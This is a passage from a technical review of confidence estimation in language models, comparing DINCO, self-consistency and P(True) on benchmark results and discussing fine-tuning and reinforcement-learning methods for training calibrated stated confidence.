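This number may overstate the conflict. When several candidates have a P(True) near 1, as in the cello example, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. The count also does not show which of the two answers was more often correct. The case for averaging therefore depends on whether it improves the scores.

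Self-consistency here is the share of all answers, including the original, that match the original. With five further samples, it is at least 1/6, even if none of them matches.

### Results on short questions

In the main tests, Wang and Stengel-Eskin allowed about ten inferences per question for each method that could use more than one. DINCO used five samples and five rivals, while self-consistency used ten samples. The table shows the TriviaQA results, with ECE first and AUROC second. "Corrected P(True)" is the score after division by the total, before averaging with self-consistency.

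| Model | P(True) | Self-consistency | Corrected P(True) | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
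| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.065 / 0.863 |

The correction raised the AUROC of P(True) for all five models and in the paper's five other comparisons, which cover biomedical questions, SimpleQA and biographies. The average gain over all ten comparisons was 0.05. The rival answers must therefore have added information about which answers were wrong.

Averaging the corrected score with self-consistency raised AUROC further for the four smaller models but lowered it for Qwen3-32B. That model's corrected score had an AUROC of 0.880, while DINCO had 0.863, practically the same as the original P(True). On biomedical questions, averaging also lowered Qwen3-32B's AUROC slightly, from 0.828 to 0.822. In both tests, the model's self-consistency ranked answers much worse than its P(True), so equal weights probably gave self-consistency too much influence.

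For Qwen3-32B, the correction made ECE worse, most likely because it pushed the scores of many correct answers too low. DINCO still had a much lower ECE than either of its parts. If self-consistency was too high on average, the two errors would partly cancel.

For Qwen3-1.7B, however, averaging the corrected score with overconfident self-consistency worsened the ECE from 0.084 to 0.177 and the Brier score from 0.164 to 0.179. DINCO still ranked the answers better than the corrected score alone, so recalibration might have put it ahead. But recalibration needs labelled data, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin designed the method for people who have none.

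They report that for the four smaller models, DINCO's ECE on TriviaQA was on average 0.077 lower than that of the best baseline, sequence likelihood. But a different baseline was better than sequence likelihood for Llama 3.2 3B, and against the best baseline for each model, DINCO's average advantage is 0.033. For Qwen3-1.7B, sequence likelihood had a lower ECE than DINCO.

### Commercial models

On SimpleQA, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out 86 of the 1,000 questions because Gemini returned an error instead of an answer. Each cell again gives ECE, then AUROC.

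| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.098 / 0.773 |
| Self-consistency | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| Corrected P(True) | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.105 / 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
| Corrected stated confidence | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.208 / 0.595 |
| DINCO with stated confidence | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

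With token probabilities, DINCO was better calibrated than its components and ranked answers better for both models. But sequence likelihood had a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO for both models, though the differences were not statistically significant, and it needs only the probabilities from a single answer. On these results, DINCO's extra computation seems hard to justify for someone who only wants to filter short answers. Sequence likelihood is much less suitable for longer texts.

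The results in the last two rows don't use token probabilities. Instead, the models list the rival answers themselves and write their confidence in each answer as a percentage. For GPT-4.1, DINCO then had a lower ECE than self-consistency (0.161 against 0.220) but a much lower AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). Self-consistency alone would therefore be better for filtering GPT-4.1's answers when token probabilities are unavailable. Gemini's results show the same trade-off, with a smaller drop in AUROC.

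DINCO's lower ECE on GPT-4.1 came with almost no improvement in Brier score (0.251, against 0.252 for self-consistency). Equal weighting is part of the problem. The corrected stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.607, and averaging it with self-consistency did not raise that figure, although agreement among samples was clearly informative. With some labelled answers, one could have given self-consistency more weight.

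### Claims in biographies

For longer texts, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used FactScore, a benchmark that breaks biographies into atomic claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. They tested two models on biographies of 183 people and used GPT-4.1 to check the claims.

| Model | P(True) | Self-consistency | Corrected P(True) | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.433 / 0.625 | 0.162 / 0.771 | 0.191 / 0.681 | 0.076 / 0.767 |
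| Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 / 0.683 | 0.197 / 0.787 | 0.123 / 0.726 | 0.172 / 0.793 |

DINCO had a lower ECE than self-consistency for both models, but AUROC barely changed. In the Atomic Calibration study, a weighted average of uncorrected scores raised AUROC on biographies by 0.010 to 0.028. The two studies used different models and weights, so their results are not directly comparable, but there is no sign here that correcting with rivals ranks biographical claims better than a simpler combination.

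DINCO was better than self-consistency at identifying which biographies were unreliable as a whole. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between a biography's average confidence and its share of true claims was 0.518 with DINCO and 0.468 with self-consistency. For Gemma, the correlations were 0.724 and 0.629, respectively.

Stated percentages worked better than P(True) in this test, unlike on SimpleQA. With percentages, DINCO's AUROC was 0.779 for Qwen3-8B and 0.808 for Gemma, and its ECE was lower than with P(True). But correcting with rival answers does not always help, since the correction alone lowered the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's percentages from 0.749 to 0.693.

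Good rivals are probably harder to find for biographical claims, because some of them, such as the claim that someone is "renowned", lack the clear set of alternatives that a birthplace has. The model's judgements can also be erratic. For the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in a certain film, one rival was that she played Chandni. Qwen3-8B gave this rival a P(True) of 0.07, but gave it 1.00 when the same statement had stray asterisks around it. Both versions were included as rivals, and the original claim's corrected score was 0.33. Without the version with asterisks, it would have been about 0.48.

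### More samples, and an untested control

Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of self-consistency samples to 100 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, but the results hardly improved and remained worse than those of DINCO with its usual ten inferences. DINCO took 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten samples, because the model has to judge the rivals as well as generate them, but self-consistency with 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO.

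This is evidence that DINCO's advantage does not come only from sampling noise in the baseline. Part of it may come from breaking ties. Two randomly chosen answers had different scores 73% of the time with ten-sample self-consistency, 83% with 100 samples and 99.8% with DINCO. However, the comparison covered only one model and one dataset.

One version of DINCO cuts the extra computation from 32% to 10% by asking the model about each rival immediately after the model generates it, in the same conversation. Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe its calibration as similar, but its AUROC was lower for all four models, by 0.013 to 0.045. One possible reason is that the model now judges the rivals as its own answers, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found inflates confidence.

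The version tested depends on its entailment weights. For Qwen3-8B, removing them raised the corrected score's ECE from 0.171 to 0.358 and lowered its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.778. Uncorrected P(True) had an AUROC of 0.817, so a correction that counts reworded answers as rivals can be worse than no correction. DINCO's AUROC also fell, from 0.879 to 0.810. Replacing the entailment model with any of three others made little difference.

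The paper does not test a plain average of self-consistency and uncorrected P(True). That test would show how much of DINCO's advantage comes from the rival answers and how much from combining two scores. The nearest baseline is the previous section's vote weighted by P(True). It ranked answers worse than unweighted voting did for all five models on TriviaQA, but it uses a different formula, so this result is only weak evidence about a plain average.

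The Brier identity from the section on combination rules gives a rough estimate of how much P(True) and self-consistency would have to differ for their equal-weight average to match DINCO. For Qwen3-8B, their Brier scores were 0.242 and 0.244, and DINCO's was 0.155. The average could match that only if the mean squared difference between the two confidence scores were about 0.35, a typical difference of 0.59. That would be a very large disagreement, so the correction probably did improve the Brier score, though perhaps partly by lowering inflated confidence scores. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-32B, the required typical difference is only about 0.42. The Atomic Calibration results imply a similar difference between the two kinds of confidence score on biographies, so a plain average might have done as well as DINCO for these two models.

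### An independent test and a simpler version

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) compares DINCO with the paper's own training method on four small models, using 2,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. It also tests a simpler correction that compares P(True) with the scores of rival answers but uses neither entailment weights nor self-consistency. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

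| Model | Stated confidence | Simpler correction | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 / 0.510 | 0.065 / 0.694 | 0.101 / 0.762 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 / 0.684 | 0.120 / 0.718 | 0.117 / 0.756 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 / 0.600 | 0.154 / 0.675 | 0.110 / 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 / 0.558 | 0.141 / 0.650 | 0.408 / 0.566 |

DINCO ranked answers best for three of the models but failed on Gemma 2 2B, where its ECE was worse than that of plain stated confidence. Hedna and colleagues blame the entailment weights, but they did not test DINCO without them.

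DINCO's default settings also changed the answers being scored, by taking the main answer from beam search. This lowered accuracy for every model. Gemma's fell from 51.6% to 32.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 57.6% to 46.6%. The AUROC comparison is therefore less reliable, because each method had to detect a different set of mistakes. The drop is also a practical problem, since a better confidence score is little use if the answers get worse. Hedna and colleagues suggest scoring the model's ordinary answer and using beam search only to find rivals.

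They also tested self-consistency with ten samples on Llama 3.2 3B, which gave an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.728. DINCO's AUROC was 0.034 higher, but its ECE was no better. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's TriviaQA test of the same model, DINCO's AUROC was 0.056 higher and its ECE was slightly better.

The simpler correction can do without entailment weights partly because most of these questions were multiple-choice, so the rivals were the other options and did not repeat one another. In the form given in the paper's appendix, it is

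score(a) = P(a)^(1/τ) / (P(a)^(1/τ) + Σ P(r)^(1/τ))

where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, this is ordinary division by the total, and the Brandt claim gets 0.45 as before. For Llama 3.2 3B, raw P(True) had an ECE of 0.161, and the correction reduced it to 0.083 at τ = 1 and 0.065 at the chosen value of 0.7. At 1.5, the ECE was 0.169, slightly worse than with no correction. The best temperature ranged from 0.7 to 3 across the four models, and finding it requires labelled answers, so some of the improvement is really recalibration. AUROC rose only from 0.673 to 0.694.

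The simpler correction did not work for every model. With Qwen 2.5 3B, it gave an ECE of 0.257 at the best of six temperatures, slightly worse than the 0.247 for the model's stated confidence.

Later methods use rivals or repeated judgements differently. *CaliDist* (ICML 2026) puts distracting material in the prompt and adjusts the model's confidence according to how much its prediction changes. *DirEAG* (2026), a method for mathematical problems, pools answers and stated confidences that the model has already given, including conflicting ones, rather than generating rivals. The paper describes DINCO as complementary.

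## Training a model to state the confidence its samples show

All the combinations described so far need extra computation for every query, usually to generate more answers. An alternative is to do the sampling once, before training, and fine-tune the model to state the confidence that its samples support. The trained model can then write an answer and a confidence score in a single pass. This method uses one kind of confidence as the training target for the other instead of fusing the two.

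### Choosing a training target

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers sample ten answers to each training question at temperature 1, and GPT-4.1 groups the answers that mean the same thing. They compute a consistency score from the groups and fine-tune the model to write that score.

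These targets need no answer key, unlike targets that count how many samples are correct, which some papers also call self-consistency. Suppose Ilse Brandt was in fact born in Graz. The table shows the target for three answers, each with ten samples.

| Training target | Answer key needed? | "Vienna", given by 6 of 10 | "Graz", given by the other 4 | "Vienna", given by all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
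| Agreement | No | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Success rate (share of samples that are correct) | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Correctness of this answer | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of success rate and correctness | Yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

### A pre-registered test on a small model

In April 2026, Cacioli tested this kind of training on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on trivia (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli preregistered the hypothesis that fine-tuning on targets from ten samples would improve this separation on new questions. The targets were success rates, from 5% when no sample was correct to 95% when all ten were.

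The registered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, most with a confidence target of 95%. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model gave even more ratings of 95 or higher than before. The hypothesis failed, and the result was "Stop" under the registered decision rules.

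Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This analysis was post hoc and exploratory, so it needs replication. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first token, which also needs only one pass. A control run used the same answers but shuffled the targets among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on matching each target to its question, not on fine-tuning in general.

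The trained model stated either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Of the answers rated 5%, 22.3% were correct, and of those rated 95%, 77.1% were. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, although replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would remove nearly all of it. The model probably wrote 5% and 95% so often because 85% of the training questions had either zero or ten correct samples. Fine-tuning on written numbers teaches a model which number is most likely rather than the average of the possible numbers, so a model that is unsure whether the target is 5% or 95% will write one of them instead of 50%.

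Without the filter, accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same as with it, so the false answers in the training data were probably not the main cause of the drop. Training changed the model's answers, so the AUROCs before and after training are for different sets of mistakes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

Cacioli reports that the original ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999 and that training preserved about three quarters of its value. This comparison is misleading because the ten-sample score counts correct answers, which requires the answer key. A score based on agreement alone would do much worse, since it misses errors that the model repeats.

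### Rewarding honest confidence with correctness labels

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence directly on correctness. The model generates responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, the reward for a response with stated confidence c is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

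p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when c = p, whatever p is. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At c = p, the expected reward is p², so answering more accurately also increases it. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40.

This method has a practical weakness, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined in September 2026. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually states. Three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. For a simplified model that chooses among fixed confidence values, the training signal for value i is

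πᵢ · (uᵢ − ū)

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and ū is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct and the model can state only 0.95 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 just 1% of the time, the signal towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If it stated each value half the time, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

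### CalibSFT

To solve this, Wang and colleagues use CalibSFT, a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that gets the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each training question and set the target confidence for each response to the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20% of the samples are correct, the target is 0.6 for a correct response and 0.1 for a wrong one. The average target over all the samples still equals the success rate of 0.2.

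Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers selected training examples so that every target value appeared equally often. The model learned to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but it learned reasoning only from the correct ones. This method keeps the low-confidence examples that Cacioli's filter removed, without teaching the model to imitate faulty solutions.

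They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge. The table lists the ECE of the stated confidence, followed by its AUROC.

| Training | Mathematics | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.344 / 0.719 | 0.469 / 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 / 0.799 | 0.255 / 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 / 0.824 | 0.312 / 0.694 |
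| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 / 0.863 | 0.182 / 0.713 |

On the general benchmarks, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made the ranking worse, so it must have improved calibration mainly by lowering confidence. Adding CalibSFT to RLCR improved both ECE and AUROC, but on the general benchmarks AUROC rose by only 0.019 while ECE fell by 0.130. Nearly all of RLCR's calibration error there was overconfidence, so most of this improvement probably also came from lowering inflated scores. On mathematics, the gain in AUROC was about twice as large. Some of it may have come from breaking ties, because the trained model used many more distinct confidence values.

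The paper also reports results for "self-consistency", which it computes as the average stated confidence within the largest group of matching answers. Adding CalibSFT to RLCR reduced the ECE of this score from 0.176 to 0.097 on mathematics and from 0.305 to 0.182 on the general benchmarks. However, the score ignores the size of the group. If two of four samples give the winning answer and each states 0.9, the score is 0.9, the same as if all four agreed at that confidence. The results are therefore further evidence that stated confidence improved, but they don't show that agreement among samples became better calibrated.

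Wang and colleagues also compared several training targets. On mathematics, fine-tuning without reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.735 with success rates as the target, 0.747 with token probabilities, 0.797 with their mixed target, and only 0.577 with a target based on agreement.

However, this was not a fair test of agreement. The researchers followed an earlier method that trains only on correct responses, and they grouped responses by the similarity of their text embeddings, with a strict threshold. For a correct response, the share of samples that agree with its final answer is the success rate. The agreement targets were lower than the success rates, so the grouping probably separated many solutions that reached the same answer in different words.

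Sampling for CalibSFT took about 147 GPU-hours, and the fine-tuning took about nine. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 questions, about 1.8 million in total. A method that samples ten extra answers per query generates the same number after about 185,000 queries, so training makes most sense for a heavily used model.

### Confidence for each claim in a long response

A single reward for accuracy and calibration is harder to use when a response contains many claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) found that such a reward led models to give all their claims high confidence. The reward also varies between responses mostly because they make different claims, which obscures the effect of better calibration.

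CURE trains a model's confidence scores and the accuracy of its claims in separate stages. First, a program checks the model's claims against retrieved evidence, and a second language model corrects the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, leaving the claims unchanged. The first model is then trained to favor the corrected version over the original. A later stage rewards true claims without training the confidence scores.

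CURE's full procedure raised the accuracy of claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, and ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. In the Atomic Calibration study, counting the samples that supported each claim gave AUROCs above 0.8 on biographies. The two studies used different claims and models, but CURE's results give no reason to think a trained single-pass score can already replace sampling for biographies.

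### P(True) as the target

Training can also use the model's own judgement as the target. Hedna and colleagues do this in SECL, the training method they compared with DINCO. Their target is an answer's P(True), corrected using rival answers, so the method needs no labels.

SECL trains the model while it is in use. A detector monitors the entropy of incoming questions for signs that the subject has changed. When it detects a change, the original model answers the next 50 questions, states its confidence and judges each answer alongside alternative answers. If the stated confidence differs from the corrected P(True) by more than one bin, a small update moves it towards the corrected P(True). Updates accumulate from one question to the next, and training uses 6% to 26% of all questions.

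A June 2026 master's thesis on the method reports that ECE fell by 56–78% on four small models, and that the trained confidence was better calibrated than the P(True) scores used as targets. This better calibration may reflect only a further shift in average confidence. The thesis lists a trade-off between calibration and discrimination among its limitations.

Part of the justification given for SECL is Kalai and colleagues' bound on generation errors, but that bound does not concern P(True), so the evidence for SECL has to come from its tests. SECL also does not transfer information from samples, since P(True) and stated confidence are both discriminative.

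### Training the generator to match the validator

FLORA, a method Rodriguez and colleagues described in July 2026, works in the opposite direction. It narrows the generator-validator gap by making what the model tends to generate better match what it accepts as correct.

The method relies on the relation between the two probabilities introduced earlier, which takes two steps to derive. An agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong can give an answer only when it believes that answer to be valid. So

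P(answer | asked for a correct one) = P(valid) · g

where g is the average probability of giving the answer when the agent believes it is valid. In the same way,

P(answer | asked for an incorrect one) = (1 − P(valid)) · h

where h is the average probability of giving it as a wrong answer when the agent believes it is invalid. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the earlier formula for the odds that an answer is valid, with r equal to h/g. FLORA assumes that r is about 1, which Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to check. The generator's corrected score s for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two generation probabilities.

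Training takes two answers to the same question and minimises

−ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of the answer that the validator prefers, s⁻ is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2. Further terms train both the generator and the validator on labelled examples.

For Gemma 4 31B on Python problems, FLORA raised the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores from 0.22 to 0.76, and the generator's AUROC from 0.729 to 0.942. Training on labels alone raised AUROC to 0.845, so labels account for part of the improvement. With Qwen 3.5 9B, FLORA gave a higher correlation than training on labels alone (0.69 against 0.56) but a lower AUROC (0.889 against 0.941), so more consistent scores are not always more accurate.

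The study did not measure expected calibration error (ECE), and its generator score is a corrected likelihood, not agreement among samples. It also used fixed sets of candidate answers, so it does not show that the trained models' usual answers improved.

### What agreement cannot teach

Even perfect training on agreement targets can leave a model certain of a wrong answer. If every sample gives Vienna as Brandt's birthplace, the target is 1.0, even though the answer is wrong. Such errors can be common even in capable models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and found that all three additional samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

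Recalibration after training could not separate unanimous wrong answers from unanimous correct ones. A model can in principle learn the difference from correctness labels, as the hidden-state classifier did in Tan and colleagues' study. P(True) targets can also help when the model gives a low P(True) to a wrong answer that it always produces, but not when it gives that answer a high P(True).

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration as consistency between a model's stated confidence and its success rate over repeated samples. They note that a model cannot compute this success rate itself, because someone has to supply the correct answers. They also warn that training for consistency alone can have degenerate solutions. For instance, if the target is how often the samples agree, a model could meet it by giving the same answer every time and stating 100% confidence.

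### Whether two signals remain after training

If training makes stated confidence follow agreement, combining the two scores may add little, because the gain from averaging depends on how much they differ. This is an inference from the Brier identity, not an experimental result. For the Brandt claim, the original scores were 0.9 and 0.4. If agreement was right, a model that learns to state 0.4 has a better-calibrated score. But averaging 0.4 with 0.4 adds nothing, and the training loses the doubt or support that the model's own judgement expressed.

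Training will not make the stated score match sample agreement perfectly, but if the differences between them are unrelated to whether the answers are true, they only add noise. The trained score could still be better than agreement among a few samples, because it can learn the average agreement for similar questions, which has less sampling noise. In that case, it would provide the same signal more reliably and take less compute.

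Correctness labels do not train the model to copy the agreement among its samples, so they are more likely to preserve a second signal. The two scores may still become more correlated because both track the truth more closely. A higher correlation, such as the one FLORA produces, therefore does not show that either score has become redundant. A direct test would check, before and after training, whether agreement predicts correctness among answers with the same stated confidence. Neither Cacioli nor Wang and colleagues report this test.

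One precaution is to keep a copy of the original model and use it to compute P(True) for the trained model's answers. SECL already uses the original model for its targets. Training would not change the copy's estimates, but running it would require a second pass for every answer, which would lose part of the saving.
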